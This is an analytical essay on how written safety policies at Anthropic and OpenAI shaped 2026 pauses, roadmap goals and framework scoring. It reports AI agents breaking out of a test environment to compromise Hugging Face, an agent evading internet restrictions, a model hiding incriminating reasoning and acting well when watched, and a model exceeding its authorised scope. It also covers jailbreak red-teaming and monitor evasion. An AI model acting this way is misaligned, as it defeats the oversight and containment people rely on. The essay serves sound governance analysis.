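Zvi Mowshowitz thinks written safety thresholds rule out very little. He calls version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and complains that Anthropic can release a model without passing any fixed checkpoint. The policy also has no threshold between the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. He is especially worried that Anthropic will stop preparing to pause, because a company that hasn't planned for a pause may be unable to carry one out when it matters.

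The policy does forbid Anthropic to weaken its protections against biological misuse or to go more than six months without a Risk Report. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger others already pose, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. An April revision let the trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. Anthropic had also promised to share completely unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 employees. Most of these rules govern who must see or approve a decision, so they would not prevent the release of a dangerous model if everyone involved approved it.

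Williams and Freund first viewed the new policy negatively but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge but use the exception to avoid pausing, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They already thought a pause was unlikely, and they point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections.

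That is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but even a small chance of a pause can have some value. If the pledge raised the chance of a justified pause from 5% to 15%, dropping it cut that chance by two-thirds. Williams and Freund themselves say the pledge made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate protections. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

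Regulation may also affect how companies word such policies. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic avoided calling its goals commitments so that missing them would not violate laws such as California's Senate Bill 53. Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal obligations. Laws that punish companies for breaking their own promises could therefore lead them to promise less, unless the laws also set a minimum.

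### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. A model reaches its Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment during a cyber evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models the company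 intended to deploy.

Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, took no part in the attack, but on 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

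By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. It wanted to use smaller runs first to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these precautions, and estimated that its new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

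The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to build a working attack on the computer running the browser. OpenAI planned to give most users a version with strict safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers got access to its full abilities first.

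OpenAI supported its decision with two main comparisons. In tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But if each attempt to get round the safeguards had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has further layers of filters and monitoring to catch such people, but its announcement gave no numerical limit on how much remaining risk would be acceptable.

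Transformer gave a less reassuring account. It described a model that could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information and was unusually aware of being tested, so the model's good results might partly reflect good behaviour under observation.

OpenAI slowed down again later in September. The Press Trust of India reported that the company had paused tool use and other training for its most capable models after an agent got round internet restrictions during a training run. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

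### Anthropic's pauses without a pledge

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in a post of 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

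Anthropic went further on 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. A pause in general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally.

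### Required, permitted or rewritten

The table compares these decisions with the policies then in force. For Anthropic, that means version 3.4.

| Decision | Did the written policy require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Probably not by itself. The immediate cause was an incident, and the policy's thresholds concern capabilities. The evidence about Astra was a second reason. |
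| OpenAI's pause of Astra work on 7 August | Yes, according to Axios, once OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough. OpenAI decided which work met the new controls. |
| Holding back OpenAI's largest run | Partly. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, but OpenAI said it was going beyond its current framework. |
| Restricting Astra's cyber abilities | It required sufficient safeguards. OpenAI chose this one. |
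| OpenAI's late September pause | Possibly, if the failed restrictions were among the safeguards for Critical models. |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly. If the model was Critical, it needed safeguards against unauthorised actions, but OpenAI might have tried to supply them through monitoring. |
| Anthropic's pauses in August | No. The policy permitted them and has no threshold for cyberattacks. |
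| Anthropic's pause in November | Not unless it had judged a model "highly capable". Otherwise the policy only permitted the pause. |

Anthropic's permission to pause comes from a passage it added in April and later reworded, in which it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its formal commitments don't cover. Anthropic says the passage only clarified a freedom it already had, so the passage can't be why it paused.

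The decision of 7 August is the best evidence that a threshold changed what a company did. OpenAI had defined the threshold before it knew about Astra, acted within a day of concluding that Astra might have crossed it, and made a real sacrifice by doing so. Both Astra and Sol needed the new monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. After 7 August, Astra also needed it whenever anyone ran it with tools, because OpenAI had found that Astra might be Critical.

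However, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company only weeks earlier, so OpenAI would have been under great pressure to be careful with a stronger model even without a written policy. Anthropic had no cyber threshold and no general promise to pause, yet it also stopped some of its riskiest work that summer. This suggests that much of the caution at both companies came from the incidents. The comparison is weak, since it covers only two companies, which had different incidents and different models. But it fits the view that the threshold affected which OpenAI projects stopped and what controls they needed, while the incidents made some kind of slowdown likely anyway.

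The threshold's wording may have mattered too. It is easy to tell whether an attack on a well-protected browser has worked, so OpenAI would have found it hard to deny what Astra had done. Whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress is much easier to argue about, and Anthropic changed its definition three times in 2026. A company that wants to keep its promise under commercial pressure should probably tie it to something an outsider could check.

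Some revisions removed safety commitments, while others proposed new ones. Anthropic removed its pledge before any pause had tested it. OpenAI paused first and then announced that it would "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment. Anthropic also plans to add rules after acting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the speed of research. In these cases the companies learned from an emergency and then wrote a rule for the next one. This can improve later decisions, but it doesn't show that the earlier rules worked.

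### Safety cases before training

The July attack exposed a weakness in policies that focus on release, because the models did their damage during testing, before OpenAI had released them. In September OpenAI proposed that a company should have a safety case, meaning a good argument that the run will be safe, before it starts a frontier training run. This would reverse the burden of proof, since threshold policies let a company continue until a test shows a dangerous ability.

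Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that confidence in safety must limit how far developers scale their systems, and that they should build safety cases step by step for more capable AI. OpenAI's treatment of its largest run in August was a crude version of this, because smaller runs had to provide evidence before the large one could restart.

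A safety case for a training run has to describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer could argue that the model won't be able to do serious harm, that it won't try to, or that the training environment will contain it. The first argument relies on a forecast, but Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. The second relies on alignment methods that he thinks still need to improve a lot. The third relies on containment, which failed in July.

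Monitoring can support a containment argument, but OpenAI's main monitoring method is becoming less reliable. The company reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. A strict judge might therefore reject every safety case for a much more capable model, while a lenient one might accept whatever the company could produce in time. AISI's researchers would probably have to reject their own sketch with current techniques. The proposal would have the most effect if an independent judge decided in advance what would count as a failure.

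Pachocki wants policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Such a mandate would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because its competitors would have to stop at the same point. Until then, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

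Anthropic's chief executive also now puts more weight on law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published with the November pause, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic is taking towards them. He argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and so encourages others to race. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could pause for longer than its collective action argument suggests, even before any law requires its rivals to pause too.

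## Whether dated public goals steer a company's safety work

A capability threshold doesn't change what a company must do until a model gets close to it. A dated goal applies from the day the company sets it, so the company can use it to build protections before they are needed. Anthropic has tried dated goals since February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

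### How the roadmap is meant to work

Anthropic sets goals with target dates in four areas: security, to protect its models from theft and tampering; safeguards, to stop people misusing them; alignment, to keep the models from causing harm on their own; and policy, to produce proposals for governments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) includes a log of changes, and its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wordings, often with a note on how confident the company was. The public versions leave out sensitive details, but all full-time employees can read the complete roadmap.

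Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function", the term it also uses for its thresholds. Many safety projects need help from several departments that the project leaders have no authority over. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says that such work may require sacrifices from other teams and conflict with commercial priorities. Suppose a security team needs engineers who are busy speeding up training. If the project has a public deadline, the team's manager can point out that missing it will make the whole company look bad, which gives other managers a reason to help even if they care little about security.

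The only penalty for missing a date is embarrassment. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments" and may change them, though it says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't achieve them. Embarrassment might still hurt Anthropic more than it would most companies. Amodei says many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, so a reputation for missing safety goals could make hiring harder.

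If a project has a 95% chance of finishing on time without a public date, adding one can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points, but if the chance is 50%, the date could add up to 50. Anthropic was "highly confident" about its two earliest goals, which were to start some research projects and write an internal report, but only moderately confident about the red-teaming goal. The early goals are therefore a weak test of the forcing function compared with the harder ones, though Anthropic's confidence may already have included any push from publication.

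### Eight goals after eight months

| Goal as Anthropic worded it | Original date | Changes | Outcome and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security research: select and begin "1-3 project(s)" | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic had begun two by 2 April and set deadlines for both. In May it moved one from 15 May to 30 September, to put resources into general security | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic in October. It gave other work priority over physical security controls |
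| Data retention: write an in-depth analysis and set new goals based on it | 1 April 2026 | None | Anthropic finished the report on 29 March. In May it decided against a new goal, because internal processes would push the work along |
| Policy: share "ambitious policy proposals" for managing AI risks globally | 1 July 2026 | None | Anthropic counts its June policy framework as meeting the goal |
| Claude's Constitution: check training data and model behaviour against it, and "thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments" | 1 October 2026 | In July Anthropic reworded the deadline for updating the public text | Anthropic retired the goal in October while it considers which alignment goals are most effective |
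| Red-teaming: match or exceed the collective ability of outside participants to find jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | None | Anthropic completed it on 6 October, after an automated system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons |
| Attack investigations: build a system that needs "minimal or no human involvement" | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything": keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to analyse them | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
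| General security: achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements | 1 July 2027 | In October Anthropic added datacentre and platform security | Open |

The wording and dates of the three open goals come from the May edition of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), and the log records no earlier changes to them.

Red-teaming is the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It wanted an in-house method that would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions against each of three generations of filter. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

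This is unlikely to be luck. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same eight questions, but the system came out ahead on all eight. If it were only as good as the best human entries, that would happen about once in 256 tries.

This may not have been the right comparison. Anthropic had promised to match the outsiders' collective ability, but these figures compare its system with the best single entry for each question. A hundred people might find 40 different jailbreaks between them, and a company that wants to fix its filters needs to know about all 40. The comparison also covered only the biological filters, although the goal mentioned chemical weapons. Anthropic judged its findings "more substantial in aggregate", the test it had set in February, and plans to publish more details.

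The security research is harder to grade. One project explores how Anthropic could work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. Its first phase was to list the necessary components and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. By October Anthropic had a list and had also built prototype environments to see how much the restrictions slowed people down. However, it had done little on the physical security controls that the wider project was supposed to include. The archive labels the work "Completed", while in the log Anthropic says more cautiously that it "broadly achieved the substantive components".

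The other project was to build a prototype of "provable inference", a way to sign a model's outputs so that they can be traced to a particular set of weights. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly modified a model. Anthropic built a prototype that checks outputs in production, and now signs all output moving through its internal systems. Signing has already caught one harmless fault.

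### Learning, reprioritising and lowering the bar

A company may change a goal because it has *learned* something about the problem that would have led to the change even if the work had been on schedule. It may be *reprioritising* because the same resources would do more good elsewhere, though the goal is still worthwhile. Or it may be *weakening the goal* because the work turned out to be hard, slow or expensive. A company that claims to have learned something should be able to name the finding, and one that claims to have reprioritised should be able to name what got the resources. If it can do neither, readers have some reason to suspect that it weakened the goal because the work was difficult.

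In late November 2026 the log had 12 entries. Five record completed goals, two add goals and one corrects a mistyped date. In the other four, Anthropic postpones, drops, rewords or retires a goal.

Anthropic postponed the isolated network project ten days before its deadline. This looks like reprioritising, because the company named the goal that got the resources instead and said it expected a bigger safety benefit from that goal. The log contains no numbers, so outsiders can't check how much work moved to the other goal or whether the project was already behind schedule.

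Anthropic also said in May that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it decided to finish the first phase anyway. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The company seems to have learned that its doubts were too strong, and it might not have learned this so soon if it had dropped the project in May instead of giving it a new date.

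Anthropic's decision not to set a new public goal for data retention is harder to classify. The company promises many customers that it will not keep their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Its February procedure allowed it either to set a new goal after the report or to announce that it wouldn't, so the decision followed that procedure. Anthropic said it had started a major project on data retention for certain future models and didn't think a public date would help. The report may have shown that a date would be useless, or the company may not have wanted to be publicly accountable for a change that some customers would dislike. Because the report is internal, readers can't tell from the public text.

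The decision also raises the question of why other projects need a public date as a forcing function if internal processes are enough for one that affects customers. Anthropic could reply that it sets dates only for projects where those processes are too weak, but it hasn't explained how it identifies those projects.

The July change concerned Claude's Constitution, the public document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic had promised to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". It now counts the 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may always have meant deployment, since the public learns little from a draft that no deployed model was trained on. But the new wording allows more delay than a plain reading of the old one. If Anthropic rewrote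 the Constitution on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 July, the deadline for publishing would move from 30 May to 29 September.

Anthropic had completed only part of the Constitution goal when it retired it. It had kept the public text up to date and made interpretability an important part of its alignment assessments. It had also checked a sample of its training data and rewards, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping was a case of learning from the results if the check was good enough to find problems. However, it looked for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude itself could detect, so it could have missed subtler ones. Six weeks later, Anthropic was improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, so it evidently thought some problems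 remained.

Anthropic also admitted that it had red-teamed its alignment arguments less than it intended, and gave no reason. In February it had expressed high confidence in the parts of these assessments that didn't involve interpretability, which presumably included much of the red-teaming. With no finding or competing project to explain the shortfall, the most natural reading is that Anthropic lowered its standard, though the team may have had more urgent work.

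Since then, alignment has been the only one of the four areas without a dated goal. Anthropic still expects to be doing consistent alignment audits by the time its AI can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could happen as early as the start of 2027.

Anthropic's renaming of provable inference to "inference verification" is another ambiguous case. Anthropic thinks several methods could give high assurance and the old name was too narrow. The change probably reflects learning, since the purpose was always to detect tampering. But a prototype can verify outputs well enough for everyday use without proving where they came from, and Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to show whether its prototype meets the original standard.

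### The policy goals for December and January

Anthropic counts its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) as meeting its first policy goal. The framework is written mainly for the US federal government, although many of its principles apply elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework covers transparency, independent evaluation and the power to block or deter dangerous deployments. In October Anthropic set two more goals. By 15 December 2026 it will publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. By 15 January 2027 it will publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

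The December proposal needs to address two gaps that Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced its partnership with the consulting firm. There were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses use AI, so the proposal will need to explain how an evaluator with such interests can remain independent.

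In late November, the latest entry in Anthropic's log was still the one from 19 October, and the company had not recorded the December goal as met. Amodei's essay of 30 November included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and the company had also privately shown US lawmakers a draft bill. *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, reports that under the bill evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the bill after it leaked. Anthropic had not published the bill itself, and the essay's outline of principles fell short of a proposal covering funding, access and independence, so at the start of December the goal was unmet but not yet late.

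The January goal is easier to meet than it looks, because Anthropic promises only to publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to. The company will probably publish a proposal, since Amodei has already outlined several measures. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes one, a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next generation. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version.

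### Setting, grading and retiring its own goals

The best argument for flexible goals is that a company learns things during the year. If Anthropic could not have changed its February list, it might have spent May on a preliminary study of isolated networks and delayed more urgent security work.

Penalties can also encourage a company to choose easy goals. Suppose it can choose an easy goal with a 90% chance of success and a benefit of 1, or an ambitious one with a 50% chance and a benefit of 3. The ambitious goal has the higher expected benefit, 1.5 against 0.9. But if failure also does 2 units of harm to the company's reputation, the expected net benefit to the company is 0.5 for the ambitious goal and 0.7 for the easy one. A company that fears harsh criticism for missing goals may therefore publish only those it is sure to reach.

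But Anthropic can use the same freedom to excuse itself. Williams and Freund object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz says the roadmap is mostly very high level but has some good details. Still, Williams and Freund think the roadmap improves on the old policy's vague promises about future protections, because concrete goals make it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic.

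The record partly supports both sides. Anthropic has admitted shortfalls that few outsiders could have discovered, and its archive of old wordings makes it much harder to change a goal quietly. But Anthropic grades itself, and its grades are most convincing where it described the test in advance. It said in February what it would compare for the red-teaming goal, whereas for the Constitution it promised to be thorough, and nobody outside the company can say how much red-teaming that required.

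Anthropic could keep its flexibility and have someone else judge whether it meets its goals. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. It has also said that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic doesn't class its roadmap goals as commitments, so it would be worth adding them explicitly to the evaluators' work. METR could then judge whether the automated system matched the outsiders' collective ability, and whether a postponement was justified.

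### Evidence that a goal moved staff or compute

Completed goals don't show that the roadmap had any effect, since Anthropic may have planned the work anyway. Its claim about forcing functions is a self-report, like the DeepMind researchers' statement that their written plans helped them. Better evidence would be that the roadmap led Anthropic to assign people or computing power differently than it otherwise would have.

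The May entry is the log's clearest statement about resources. The isolated network project lost resources ten days before its public deadline, so that date had little influence. But the resources went to another roadmap goal, which might have gained some of its priority from being on the roadmap.

Much larger changes came in the autumn. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks,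 from November to January. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security improvements are still inadequate in January.

This shift was costly, but it's hard to credit to the roadmap. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation. Amodei doesn't mention the roadmap in that passage. Alignment was one of the main reasons for the delay, and Anthropic had just retired its only dated alignment goal.

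The company's other public documents did not make the delay easy to predict either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October filing for a share sale that it would not slow development on its own. A month later, the company delayed a major training run without waiting for its competitors.

The roadmap may still have influenced the reassignments. Two of its goals, on automated attack investigations and on monitoring the company's own AI development, are due on 1 January. Staff who moved to safeguards and monitoring could be working on them. Managers may also have used the list of security improvements to decide where to send people. Anthropic could clarify this by saying how many of the reassigned staff are working on each goal, and whether their managers had asked for them before the goal existed.

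An evaluator inside Anthropic could look for stronger evidence in staffing and compute records. The most useful document would be a budget from before the company set the goal, since it would show what the company already planned to spend. The evaluator could also compare the project with similar safety projects that had no public date, such as the work on data retention. Suppose the red-teaming team grew from 20 people to 30 over six months, while comparable teams without public goals grew from 20 to 26. The goal might account for four of the ten extra people.

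Comparing a company's public goals with its internal ones could mislead, because executives may publish goals for the projects they already care about most. To avoid this, Anthropic could draw up ten goals that it is equally willing to publish, pick five at random to publish, and keep the other five as internal targets with the same dates. If the public five received more staff and compute, or were finished on time more often, publication would be the most likely cause. Ten goals would give only a rough answer, but the company could repeat the experiment each year. Evaluators would have the full list from the start, so nobody could quietly drop an internal goal that was going badly.

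Williams and Freund propose minimum staffing for the roadmap goals, which would be a simpler change. A company could meet the minimum by relabelling people who already do similar work, so an evaluator would need to check what those people did before. But a staffing minimum is useful even when the research fails, because the company can still meet it. For example, a company can promise that 30 people will spend the year on a new alignment method, and an outsider can count them, even though nobody can promise that the method will work by October.

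## How to test a strategy against new evidence

One can check whether a strategy still holds up by scoring the document against fixed criteria, comparing the group's results with its own goals, or asking whether its assumptions about the world are still true. Comparing results with goals is not always enough. For example, an outsider can confirm that a company kept its promise to have 30 people on staff, but the work those people are doing may no longer make sense.

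### Scoring the document

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. It used 65 criteria adapted from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One criterion is whether the company has defined the maximum risk it will accept in each area, which for biological weapons could be a number of deaths. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

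Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best-scoring policy on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by borrowing from each other. They could improve especially in governance, such as having a risk officer or an internal audit, where the median was 20% and copying the best policies would give 75%. For analysing and evaluating risk, copying the best policies would give only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt good governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

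The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Its 37 indicators cover more than policies, and include safety benchmarks, incident handling, military work and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and chose how to weight each indicator. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the previous edition also gave few grades above a C.

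Anthropic and OpenAI lead both rankings, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the institute based its section on safety frameworks on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The rankings also disagree in places. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Index puts it well behind. When Stelling and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier edition, they explained that they scored only written commitments and that Google DeepMind's were vaguer.

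A company can raise a score like SaferAI's by writing a better document. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had contributed to G42's policy. They also warn that their criteria measure whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process works. A company could set its capability thresholds so high that dangerous capabilities wouldn't trigger them, and still score well for having thresholds.

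### Does a high score predict conduct?

Some cases are discouraging. xAI shares the top score for promising to publish its risk assessments, yet it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. OpenAI had the best evidence on risk assessment in the Index, but its agents attacked Hugging Face a month after the cut-off date. Between the two editions of the Index, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, and its overall grade stayed at C+. The reviewers criticised the change and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

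On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI both made costly pauses later in 2026, as one might expect if high scores predict caution. But these companies also had some of the most powerful models, so they had more to be cautious about. A few cases like these can't settle the question. The Future of Life Institute itself calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what companies do, and says it can't independently verify companies' claims.

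A researcher could test this properly by taking SaferAI's twelve scores, choosing a measure of conduct in advance, and checking a year later whether the two correlate. The measure might be whether each company published the test results it had promised with every major release. With twelve companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could detect only a strong relationship. The share of promises kept could also mislead, because a company that keeps 30 of its 40 promises would score worse than one that keeps all five, but may well be safer.

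Scores are probably more useful for following one company over time. Google DeepMind revised its policy while SaferAI was working on the study. The old version gave doubling the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and named three councils involved in governance. The new version refers only to acceleration "from historical rates" and to an "appropriate governance function", and it scored lower on the relevant criteria. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, and they recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons. Such a log would also have helped readers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which dropped several research topics without explanation. Without reasons, a falling score is hard to interpret, because a company may lose as many points for dropping a useless safeguard after testing it as for dropping a good one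 to save money.

### Comparing results with the plan's own goals

A group's own goals are in some ways a fairer standard, because no outsider chose them. But the result depends on how clear the goals were and who decides whether the group has met them, as with Anthropic's self-graded roadmap.

MIRI judged its own research harshly. In 2017 it began looking for a new foundation for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual ways of training neural networks. In December 2019 it thought it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, executive director Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the research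 back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

Soares didn't know why the research had failed. Perhaps the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the theory was wrong. The cause affects what to do next, since a badly run project might deserve a second attempt but a wrong theory doesn't. Comparing results with goals reveals a shortfall, but finding the cause takes further work. Outsiders couldn't do that work here because MIRI kept most of this research private.

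A group can also meet all its goals and still be wrong. The sabotage team might catch nine in ten planted cases, as it had hoped, and still miss real sabotage, so it has to examine its assumptions.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into the future, which works badly when the world changes unpredictably. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report for the Army, describes how to start from an existing plan and identify what would have to be true for it to work. James Dewar's later book of the same name describes five steps.

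The first step is to list the plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones. Dewar suggests showing the list to people who weren't involved and telling them that these are all the important assumptions the planners could think of. A fresh reader will often notice one that is missing.

The second step is to find the assumptions that are both *load-bearing* and *vulnerable*. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false during the period the plan covers. To find such events for the Army, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and had to work out the Army's current purpose by asking only ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought would matter most. Dewar and colleagues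 advise against discarding unlikely events too soon. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and few planners would have named the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most likely reason for that to change.

The third step is to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption is failing. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake, which makes it difficult to choose. Suppose the Army wants to know whether the United Nations is replacing the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention wouldn't prove it, and neither would three in the next four conflicts, so planners have to decide in advance how many would be enough.

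The oil company Shell chose better signposts when considering an expensive platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic. The investment relied on gas prices staying high, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet oil and gas. Shell expected any thaw to begin with economic reform, so it identified politicians and economists who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1985 Gorbachev made one of those economists his chief adviser. By 1993 the limit looked likely to fall.

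In the last two steps, planners choose what to do now. A *shaping action* is meant to keep an assumption true, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date, getting an unreliable car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. To find hedging actions, planners imagine that the assumption has already failed and work out what they would wish they had done.

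For the sabotage team, the result might look like this:

| Load-bearing, vulnerable assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sabotage leaves the same traces as planted sabotage | The monitor catches fewer than half of the cases that outsiders plant | Train the monitor on a wider range of planted cases | Keep the agent's old work so that a better monitor can recheck it |
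| The agent can't tell tests from ordinary work | Researchers can read from its internal calculations whether it is in a test | Build the tests from real customers' jobs | Require human approval for the agent's riskiest changes |
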